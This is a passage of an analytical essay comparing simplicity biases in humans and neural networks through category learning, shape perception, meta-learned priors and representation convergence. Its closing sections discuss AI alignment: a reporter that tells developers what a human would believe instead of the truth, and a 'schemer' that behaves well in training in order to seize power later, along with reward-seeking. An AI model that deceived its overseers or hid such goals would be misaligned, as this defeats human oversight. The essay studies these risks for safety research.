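The researchers also trained two sets of 50 networks. Each network received pictures of the two shapes and the coordinates of the dots. A standard image network, already trained on photographs, processed the pictures, and the layers above it learned the task. The training set had 250,000 trials, each with the correct answer.

Networks trained to find the source had sensitivities close to the ideal for all four penalties and varied much less than people did. Networks trained to pick the nearest shape had sensitivities close to 0. Piasini and colleagues conclude that people have a general preference for simplicity, while these networks have one only if training rewards it.

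That conclusion needs some care because the comparison is uneven. The networks learned from hundreds of thousands of answers, while the people had an instruction, a short tutorial and very little feedback. People with as much practice at picking the nearest shape might lose the preference too. Even the instruction had some effect, since their sensitivity to dimensionality halved. The experiment shows that people bring the preference to a task that gives no reason for it, but it doesn't rule out that enough training would remove it.

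In the public reviews, one reviewer asked whether sensitivity to a penalty amounts to a preference for simpler shapes. The authors replied that the preference is visible without their statistical model, because people chose the simpler shape more often when the dots were equally far from both. The same reviewer noted that the study used only four pairs of shapes. The authors answered that two of the penalties vary with the position of the dots, so the experiment covers more than four cases, but they agreed that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing. Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the fly. This reviewer proposed checking whether the penalties people neglect are also the ones that networks need the most examples to learn, which nobody appears to have done yet.

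### A rule with two exceptions

The other comparison used a much simpler task. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 207 people learned to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs covered every combination of three features with two values each. One feature, such as the wings, was enough to classify six of them correctly, and the other two were exceptions. This is type V of the six category types, equivalent to the lamp that follows the first switch with two exceptions.

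Everyone saw 240 bugs in five blocks, with feedback after each. The number of exceptions was the same in every condition, and only the order differed. In the mixed condition, a quarter of the bugs in every block were exceptions. In the simple-to-complex condition, the share rose from none in the first block to half in the last, and in the complex-to-simple condition it fell from half to none.

The networks had three inputs, 32 hidden ReLU units and one output, and they started from very small weights. Each of the 207 networks was paired with one person and trained on exactly the bugs that person saw, in the same order.

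In the mixed condition, people learned the rule first. By the third block, 48 per cent were answering as if there were no exceptions, and 25 per cent were using the rule with its exceptions. People were right about the exceptions only 44 per cent of the time in the first block, which is worse than guessing. All 63 networks in this condition went through the same stage, with accuracy on the exceptions falling below chance early in training.

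At the end, the people and networks classified all eight bugs without feedback. The table gives the percentage of each group whose answers best matched each strategy.

| Order of training | Rule with exceptions, people | Rule with exceptions, networks | Rule only, people | Rule only, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Mixed | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
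| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The simple-to-complex order helped both people and networks learn the exceptions, and the reverse order harmed both, but the effect of order was about twice as large in people. After simple-to-complex training, people also got better at the ordinary bugs, while the networks got slightly worse. When Rubruck and colleagues added a final mixed block to the networks' training, this decline disappeared and most of the gain on the exceptions remained. The decline therefore came from seeing so many exceptions just before the test.

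### How much of the match the researchers fitted

The similar learning curves are weak evidence that people and networks learn in a similar way, because some of the resemblance comes from fitting. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and random noise in the hidden units and kept the one whose accuracy was closest to people's during training. They also fitted a lapse rate, the share of responses replaced by a coin toss. The best-fitting value was 30 per cent, so even a network that had learned the task perfectly would have scored only 85 per cent.

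The benefit of the simple-to-complex order is better evidence because it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations. The researchers also checked whether networks resembled people in the same condition more than people in other conditions. The average gap between people's and networks' shares of each strategy was 0.091, compared with about 0.120 when networks were assigned to conditions at random. The difference is statistically clear but not large.

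The poor early results on the exceptions also have more than one explanation. A learner that used no rule and judged each bug by its resemblance to others would also get the exceptions wrong at first, because any bug that differs from an exception in just one feature belongs to the opposite category. People's reaction times fit the use of a rule somewhat better. Early on, people answered exceptions as quickly as other bugs, as if they were looking at a single feature. From the third block onwards, they took about 8 to 11 per cent longer over exceptions.

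The formula for this lamp in the section on measures suggests why a network begins with the rule. It is a sum of four products of switches with coefficients of equal size, and only one of them, x₁, involves a single switch. A weighted sum of the inputs can capture only that term, so a network that starts from small weights learns it first.

### Unlearning a simple rule

Rubruck and colleagues attribute the effect of order to changes inside the network. As it learns the rule, its hidden-unit values for the eight bugs end up almost on a single line, and the features that identify the exceptions nearly vanish from them. A feature that hardly affects the hidden units produces only small corrections, so the network has trouble recovering it. Increasing the number of exceptions gradually helps bring those features back.

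They measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where the λ_i are the variances of the internal values along independent directions. If all the variation is along one direction, the ratio is 1, and if it is spread equally over two, the ratio is 2. At the end of training it averaged 2.37 after the simple-to-complex order and 2.27 after the mixed order. That gap is small, but networks with higher ratios were much more accurate on the exceptions (a correlation of 0.70).

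If this explanation is right, the simple-to-complex order should help most when a learner starts with too simple an idea of the task. A second experiment tested this prediction with 1,027 people. Half first practised on other bugs that they could sort by one feature, while the rest practised on bugs that required an "exclusive or" of two features. Everyone then learned the rule with exceptions, in either the mixed or the simple-to-complex order.

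The gradual order raised the share of people using the correct strategy in the last block from 41.7 to 78.8 per cent after one-feature practice, and from 51.4 to 73.4 per cent after two-feature practice. The networks showed the same pattern, gaining 5.1 percentage points on the exceptions after one-feature practice and 1.8 points after two-feature practice. The researchers fitted only the lapse rates anew for this experiment, which makes it the study's strongest evidence that people and networks have something in common.

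When the researchers froze the network's hidden layer and trained only the output weights, the type of practice no longer mattered, which also supports the proposed cause. Nobody measured the corresponding changes in people's brains, so the evidence that people form a compressed internal representation comes only from reaction times. People who had concentrated most on the relevant feature during one-feature practice gained more from the gradual order.

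### Why the two results are compatible

Rubruck and colleagues followed learning over 240 trials, and many of their bug-sorting networks started with a simple solution but dropped it once enough answers contradicted it. The networks that judged dots and shapes may also have had a brief preference for simple solutions early in training, but Piasini and colleagues report only results from after training had finished.

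Feedback also matters for people. In the bug task, people found out after every choice whether they were right, and many abandoned the simple rule. The people who judged dots and shapes had almost no information that could have corrected their preference. Both results fit the idea that people and networks can learn to override a simplicity bias when the feedback is good enough.

The two studies also measure the simplicity of different things. The bug study looks at the rule the learner uses, which is a function from bugs to answers, while the dot study looks at how flexible the compared shapes are. A network could be strongly biased towards simple functions and still have no preference for simple shapes. "Pick the nearer shape" is arguably a simpler function than the ideal policy, because it depends only on distance, not on length, curvature or the ends of lines. A bias towards simple functions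 could therefore lead a network to ignore all four penalties.

There is fairly good evidence that small networks, like people, tend to learn simple rules first. This doesn't imply that both prefer less flexible explanations. The best direct test of that preference found a clear difference between people and networks, although the two had very different training.

### An autoencoder that sorts objects

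The bug task covers only one of the six category types. Ordinary networks trained to classify have long had trouble reproducing the human order of difficulty for all six, mainly because of type II, in which two features have to match. People usually find type II easier than type IV, the majority rule, but ordinary networks tend to learn type IV first because a weighted sum of the features is enough to solve it.

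Kurtz (2007) proposed a different kind of network in *The divergent autoencoder (DIVA) model of category learning*. It has one shared internal code and a separate decoder for each category. When the network sees a member of category A, it tries to rebuild the object through decoder A, and training corrects only that decoder and the shared encoder. To classify a new object, the network rebuilds it through both decoders and compares the errors, E_A and E_B:

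P(A) = (1/E_A) / (1/E_A + 1/E_B)

If the error is 0.1 for category A and 0.4 for category B, the network chooses A with a probability of 80 per cent. Its decision depends on how well the object fits each category's pattern, so it does not have to learn a boundary between the two. Kurtz reported that the model reproduced the classic human order of difficulty for the six types.

A simplified calculation suggests why type II is easy for a model like this. Coding each feature as −1 or +1 makes the eight objects the corners of a cube. If each decoder can keep only two linear directions of variation among its four objects, the average squared error that remains is as follows.

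| Category type | Error on the category's own members |
|---|---|
| I (one feature) | 0 |
| II (two features match) | 0 |
| III | 0.29 |
| IV (majority) | 0.25 |
| V (rule with exceptions) | 0.16 |
| VI (parity) | 1 |

The members of a type I or type II category lie on a flat plane through the cube, so two directions describe them perfectly, which isn't true of the other types. As in the human results, types III, IV and V are close together and parity is far worse. Types I and II tie on this score, but type I is still easier, because rebuilding an object through the wrong decoder gives an error of 4 in type I and only 2 in type II. The real model has nonlinear units and a shared code that it must learn, so this calculation is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

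By this account, a category is simple if its members vary in few directions, which is a form of low rank. Unlike average sensitivity, this measure ranks type II correctly. But the model's designer chose the narrow code and separate decoders, so its success doesn't show that the categories people find easy are also easy for autoencoders in general.

The order of difficulty for people is also less fixed than it once seemed. *Human learning of elemental category structures* (Kurtz et al., 2013) reports eight experiments in which type II was easier than type IV only under particular conditions, and the order sometimes reversed. The results suggest that the order depends partly on people putting rules into words, a process the autoencoder doesn't model.

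### Squares, baboons and pretrained networks

Simplicity also affects how people see shapes. A square can be described in a few words because its sides are equal and its angles are right angles, while an irregular four-sided figure needs a list of measurements. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Sablé-Meyer and colleagues tested whether this regularity affects how well people, baboons and neural networks tell shapes apart.

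People saw six four-sided figures and had to find the odd one out. The odd figure had one corner moved by the same amount whatever the shape, but people did much better with squares or rectangles than with irregular figures. This was true of French adults, kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with no formal education, so schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Baboons learned the task but, unlike people, showed no advantage for regular shapes, even after long training. Convolutional networks trained on photographs matched the baboons' pattern of errors, but neither they nor a variational autoencoder matched the human pattern. A model that listed exact properties, such as parallel sides and right angles, came close to matching people. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues suggested that people, unlike baboons, represent shapes in something like a symbolic language.

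Later work weakened the claim about networks. In *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024), Campbell and colleagues tested much larger models trained on far more data. In several geometric tasks, regularity and complexity affected these models in a more human-like way, even though the models had no built-in geometric symbols. The failure of one generation of networks is therefore poor evidence about networks in general.

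The later result doesn't show that the bias is inherent in large networks, because they could have learned it from things people make. Their training pictures contain many buildings, signs, screens and diagrams, which are full of right angles and parallel lines. A language model could pick up a human preference from text in a similar way.

### Giving a network a simplicity prior

If training data can produce a human-like bias, researchers might be able to give a network one on purpose. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it learns new ones faster.

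The researchers began with a Bayesian model that builds formal languages from basic operations, such as joining two strings or repeating one any number of times. Languages that need fewer operations are more probable, so the model has an explicit prior for simplicity. The researchers drew languages from it at random to train an LSTM, a network that reads strings symbol by symbol. For each language, they briefly trained a copy of the network on some strings and tested it on others. They then used the copy's test errors to adjust the original network's starting weights. After 25,000 rounds, these weights allowed the network to learn a new language quickly.

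McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 languages that other researchers had used to evaluate a Bayesian learner. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, and about a tenth as many as the same network with random starting weights. It could also learn from 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, a dataset far too large for the Bayesian learner. After training on this English, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network, except on some special tests such as long chains of nested phrases.

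To check that the network had acquired the intended bias, the researchers removed the repetition operation from the practice languages. The network then did worse on new languages that required repetition. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, applied the same general approach to learning concepts from a few examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* treats results like these as a reason to doubt that rule-like biases require explicit symbols.

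### Prior or mechanism

In a direct reply, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that the network acquires a set of useful parts. An LSTM can count, for instance, but it rarely learns to do so from a handful of strings. Training on languages that require counting could leave a counter in the starting weights for the network to use in later tasks.

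Goodale and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. They created 5,000 languages with known description lengths and varied how often the network practiced on simple and complex ones. If the network acquires the prior of its practice languages, practicing on mostly complex languages should make it worse at learning simple rules. They found no real difference between the two kinds of practice, and both were much better than none.

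Networks then practised on just one language, with the symbols reshuffled each time. Practice on a^n b^n c^n alone, in which each string has equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, helped as much as practice on the 5,000 languages, even though a prior learned from a single language should be useless for any other. Practice on a language that needs no counter or similar device helped little. GRUs, which are similar to LSTMs but can't count in this way, gained nothing from practice on a^n b^n c^n.

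These results are hard to explain if a prior for simplicity caused the improvement. They also suggest another reading of McCoy and Griffiths's check. Removing repetition from the practice languages changes the prior, but it also removes the chance to develop a mechanism for repetition, so both explanations predict the result. However, Goodale and colleagues did not look inside their networks for counters, and they tested fewer target languages with a different scoring method. Their "complex" practice set was also limited to medium complexity, because a language's complexity has no upper limit.

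*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning. Meta-learning only changes the network's starting weights, and nothing in the later training penalises a complicated solution. Stopping early could have a similar effect to a prior, because it keeps the network close to those weights. But Well and colleagues see no reason why solutions close to the starting weights should be the ones that count as simple under the Bayesian model.

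McCoy and Griffiths trained their networks on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the networks fitted the training strings better but did worse on new ones. This was clearest in languages with a wide variety of strings, where memorising the training set helps little.

They also questioned the score, which is based on only the 25 most probable strings in a language. After training on 1,000 strings of a^n b^n, with n no higher than 16, the network got a perfect score. But it correctly predicted where strings should end only up to n = 38, and ended longer ones too early. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose to n = 45. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for any length.

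How serious this failure is depends on what the network is used for. Strings with n above 38 come up about once in five million in that language, so the network is an excellent approximation for ordinary use. It also handled strings much longer than those in its training data. But a person who has understood the rule "as many b's as a's" doesn't start making systematic counting errors at n = 39. As in the experiments where training moved networks away from exact solutions, fitting the probable strings closely didn't guarantee that the network had learned the simple rule behind them.

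### Starting from a prior and learning from people

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) avoided some of these objections by training a transformer to give the same answers as a Bayesian model when shown a few examples in its input. The transformer's weights don't change on a new task, so the result doesn't depend on when training on that task stops. In one test, its answers to new problems correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. A network can behave almost exactly as if it had a prior that researchers chose, at least on problems like those in its training.

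Lake and colleagues then trained the network further on people's actual answers. The resulting changes in the network show where people depart from the prior. For the classic category types, the team started from a prior that favours short logical rules and used data from 48 younger and 48 older adults. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answers of people left out of its training data, so higher (less negative) scores mean better predictions.

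| Model | Score on new participants |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −5,554 |
| Network trained only to copy a Bayesian model | −5,601 |
| Network trained only on people | −5,925 |
| Network trained on both | −5,261 |

The network trained only on human data did worst, so the simplicity prior was a useful starting point. But people relied on simple rules more than the prior would predict. After the first block of trials, one-feature rules best described 2 per cent of cases for the network trained to copy the Bayesian model. Once that network had also been trained on human data, the figure was 17 per cent for younger adults and 5 per cent for older adults. In a larger set of 108 logical concepts, training on human data also shortened the network's rules by an average of 2.2 operations.

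A number game shows that what counts as a simple rule can differ between people and the Bayesian model. Participants learned that a computer program had produced 66 and 78 and had to guess which other numbers up to 100 it might produce. The model gave "multiples of 6" the highest probability, 53 per cent, and "even numbers" only 5 per cent. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so two random draws are about ten times as likely to be 66 and 78 under the first rule as under the second. People mostly overlooked "multiples of 6" or found it less convincing. The network that had learned from them gave "even numbers" a probability of 46 per cent.

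"Multiples of 6" is the better explanation by the Bayesian Occam factor, but "even numbers" is more familiar and easier to think of. People's preference for a simple rule led them to the more flexible explanation in this game, but people who judged dots and shapes preferred the less flexible one.

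## Arguments that rely on machines and people finding the same things simple

In the number game, people and the Bayesian model saw the same two numbers and both preferred simple rules, but they would disagree about whether the program might also produce 50. Several arguments in AI research depend on how common such disagreements are. Developers can check an AI system's answers only in some situations, and elsewhere they have to rely on it to generalise as they would. A shared simplicity bias seems to give them a reason to expect this:

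1. People and networks both favour simple hypotheses among those that fit the data.
2. They rank those hypotheses in the same order of simplicity.
3. Therefore, from the same data, they will generalise in the same way.

The weak point in these arguments is the claim that people and machines rank things by simplicity in the same order. People and ordinary networks differ in which of the six category types they learn more easily, and Mingard's plain and convolutional networks ranked functions differently from each other.

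The two rankings only have to agree on which of the rules that fit the data is simplest, and more data leaves fewer such rules. But even a shared ranking guarantees little agreement if the bias towards simplicity is weak. If a person and a network each independently choose the simplest fitting rule 70 per cent of the time, they both choose it only 49 per cent of the time.

### Green, grue and the third switch

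Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows how much depends on the vocabulary a learner starts with. Goodman calls a thing grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds not examined by then.

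"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps green and blue, would find "green" more complicated, because they would define a green thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before the date and bleen otherwise.

The same thing can happen with the seven-switch lamp. Suppose the 64 visible rows are those with the seventh switch down, and the lamp follows the third switch in all of them. One network gets the seven switches as inputs. A second network gets the same inputs, but with the third switch replaced by a signal that is 1 when the third and seventh switches differ. This signal equals the third switch in every visible row, so both networks train on exactly the same digits.

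If both networks favour one-input rules, the first predicts that the lamp follows the third switch, the second predicts that it follows the signal, and they give opposite answers in all 64 hidden rows. The third-switch rule has an average sensitivity of 1 on the first network's inputs, and the signal rule has 2. On the second network's inputs, the scores are reversed. The networks have the same bias and data, and they disagree only because their inputs make different rules simple.

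Goodman's own solution was that people trust "green" because they have used it successfully in many past predictions. A language model could pick up this habit from human text, but a network trained on raw sensor readings has no such history to copy.

The invariance theorem says that a rule's complexity in one programming language differs from its complexity in another by at most a constant c. Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner gives each rule f a prior of 2^(−K(f)) and always predicts the more probable of two answers. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, and the true rule is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most K(f) mistakes. A learner that uses a different language makes at most K(f) + c. This bound is useful over a million predictions, but not for a table as small as the lamp's.

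The theorem also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Emeralds examined before Goodman's date can't count against "grue", so a learner that favours it will keep doing so however many it sees before then. Carlsmith (2023) doubts in *Scheming AIs* that one can always ignore the constant. Carlsmith suggests that discussions of simplicity often assume it is an objective property that every measure tracks imperfectly. Such a property would support a shared ranking, but Carlsmith does not assume it exists.

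### Whether networks converge on shared concepts

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different designs and training data are coming to represent the world in the same way. A representation here is the list of numbers a network produces from an input. These numbers aren't directly comparable between networks, so the researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. They find each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate the share that the two sets have in common.

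Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models when the language models received captions of Wikipedia images and the vision models received the images.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: few representations work well for many tasks, larger models are better able to reach the best one, and simplicity bias steers networks away from needlessly complicated alternatives. They propose that this bias gets stronger as models grow. They cite earlier research for the bias itself, and their comparisons don't separate its effect from those of the other two causes. The evidence on size is mixed. Teney and colleagues found that adding units to each layer made no difference to the complexity of untrained networks, but Peleg and Hein found that it improved the results of gradient descent.

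If simplicity leads very different networks to one representation, people might share that representation. As evidence, Huh and colleagues point to similarities between networks and brains. They also estimated how alike colours are from how often they occur together, once in text and once in images, and both results roughly matched human perception. But they acknowledge that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could produce a resemblance without any general tendency to converge.

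John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a different reason to expect shared concepts. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, summarise nearly everything about it that matters from across the room. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world can be summarised like this, that human concepts are such summaries, and that many other kinds of learner will find the same ones.

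The relevant measure of simplicity is how little information is needed to capture everything that matters at a distance. It has the advantage of depending on the world rather than on a programming language. However, it can't rule out "grue", because a reversible recoding of a summary contains the same information. Two learners could therefore keep the same facts about the gas and still extrapolate from them differently.

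The evidence for convergence is disputed. In Huh and colleagues' comparison, the highest agreement between language and vision models was 0.16 out of 1, which means they shared on average fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours for each picture. That is still far above the roughly 1 per cent that two unrelated models would share by chance in a collection of 1,000 pictures.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Comparing many pairs of layers can also raise the score, because the best of many scores tends to be high by luck. They corrected for both effects by calculating what scores would arise if the inputs were matched at random. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the tendency for larger models to be more similar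 then largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, but not for measures based on neighbours. Larger models became more similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score over all layers can itself make the trend disappear, so they consider it an open question whether whole representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to.

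Some of the similarity may come from architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their average similarity was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, so training made them less alike. Their representations were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. These scores come from a measure of whole representations, the kind that Gröger and colleagues think needs correcting. Even so, they are a reason not to treat all similarity as evidence that models have learned about the same world.

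A version of Goodman's problem also arises when we compare representations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess convergence without first deciding which differences between representations to ignore. Suppose two networks each represent 100 pictures with 1,000 numbers per picture. Unless some pictures are redundant, a linear formula can turn either set of representations exactly into the other, even if the networks have nothing in common. Convergence on these pictures is therefore guaranteed if we treat representations as equivalent whenever such a formula exists, but models of different designs will almost never pass if we require all distances to match.

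*The Concept of Representation in ML*, a philosophical critique from 2026, adds that similar representations need not be about the same thing. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and its behaviour doesn't settle which of the two its brain represents.

To support the claim about simplicity, researchers would need a complexity measure that ranks representations in the same order for different architectures, and evidence that networks converge because they learn the simpler representations. So far, researchers have tested how similar the representations are, but not how simple they are.

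### Reporting the facts or predicting human beliefs

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider what happens if human concepts are not simple for a machine. In their example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks normal, but the predictor's internal values may contain the information that the diamond is gone. To extract this information, developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply training answers only for cases that people can judge.

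Two kinds of reporter fit those answers. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. The two disagree only when the video is misleading, which is when developers most need the truth.

The relevant measure is the length of the reporter's description once the predictor is available. If the predictor represents the diamond in roughly human terms, the translator only has to find and read out the right value. If the predictor's concepts have no simple human counterparts, the translator could be very long. The simulator needs a model of human judgement, but the predictor may already contain one. Christiano and colleagues worry that the translator will get longer as predictors become more sophisticated, while the simulator stays about the same length. They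 consider penalties for long or slow reporters, among other remedies, and describe possible cases in which training would still favour the simulator.

Errors in the training answers also favour the simulator. Suppose people get 1,000 out of a million answers wrong because the video misled them. A good simulator reproduces those errors, but a translator needs a list of them as exceptions. By the two-part formula, that list takes about 11,400 bits, so the translator has to be that much shorter than the simulator to tie with it.

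The main reply is that the worst case may not occur. If Wentworth is right, a predictor will probably have a concept much like "diamond", and the translator will be short. Some experiments are encouraging. Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and simple linear formulas applied to the models' internal values could usually still recover the right answer. But people could check the answers to the questions in these experiments, and nobody seems to have measured how long either kind of reporter would be for a predictor that knows much more than its developers.

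### Simple goals and scheming

Carlsmith's report examines whether training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model could also do well in training because its goal is what the developers reward, something that nearly always goes with that, or the reward itself. These goals are fairly specific, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because getting through training with the goal unchanged would help achieve it.

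The counting argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer, because schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that do well in training. Carlsmith hesitates to accept this version because it treats every such model as equally likely. Carlsmith finds a looser version more persuasive: since there are many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is a good reason to dismiss it.

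The simplicity argument is that training can select the simplest of the many goals a schemer could have, while the other kinds of model need goals that may be more complicated. "Simple" could mean that a short program can do the same as the network, or that the network uses few parameters. Carlsmith mostly uses the parameter count and estimates that the advantage is tiny. A schemer has to understand what its developers want anyway, so it saves only on the extra parameters needed to turn one concept rather than another into a goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save about 50 parameters at most, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

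Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why simplicity matters. If a simple goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, the difference is negligible. But if training produced a goal of complexity K bits with probability 2^(−K), as is roughly true of truth tables in some random networks, a 50-bit advantage would favor the simpler goal by about 10^15 to 1.

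Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training might produce a model with that goal even if hydrogen had never mattered in its training. Carlsmith doubts this, and thinks that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning, such as checking whether it is safe to act, probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

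Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that, by the same reasoning, networks should never generalise. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples get most of the other problems wrong. Counting these functions would therefore predict that networks fail on new problems, but they do generalise on this task.

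Belrose and Pope also object to the simplicity argument for scheming. If "simple" means having a short description in a code that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, they argue, then it just means "likely", and we can't use intuitions about simplicity to work out which goals are likely. If it refers to the biases that researchers have observed in networks, they think the evidence counts against scheming, because networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

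That last point is weaker than it looks if simplicity is measured by average sensitivity. Like the lamp that is on only when all seven switches are up, a model that misbehaves only in very rare circumstances could score almost as low as one that never misbehaves.

Replies below the essay defend a corrected version of the counting argument that weights each goal by its probability. A thousand goals that each take ten more bits to state than the intended one would then have about the same total weight as the intended goal, since 2^10 is 1,024. This version doesn't predict that networks fail to generalise, because complicated functions get very little weight. But applying it requires a list of goals and their lengths, which nobody has.

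Another commenter cites a video-game agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead, a typical shortcut. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training games was enough to correct this. Many strange goals would also have fitted those games, but the agent learned the intended one.

The simplicity argument depends on how many parameters it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal, which nobody seems to have measured. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) comes fairly close by estimating the local learning coefficient of agents that learn by reward in a small grid world. During training, the agents moved from simple strategies that did badly to more complex ones that did well. But the coefficient measures the complexity of a whole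 strategy, and two agents with equally complex strategies could have very different goals.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and examined which goals they learned. An agent trained to reach a red cross could have learned to seek crosses, red things or only red crosses. When the agents were offered pairs of objects, shape usually mattered more than colour. Their choices were fairly consistent. In 89.7 per cent of new pairs, a single score for each object was enough to predict which one an agent would choose more often. Goals learned in an early stage of training often persisted after the agents had learned a different one, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Ranking goals by simplicity alone would not account for this effect of order.

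Training could also favour a general goal even if that goal isn't simple. The toy model in *Physics of RL* includes reasoning aimed at reward in general, and other behaviours that earn reward without any reasoning about it. When training in this model is varied enough, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start.

The evidence on whether real models become reward-seekers conflicts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of training and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.
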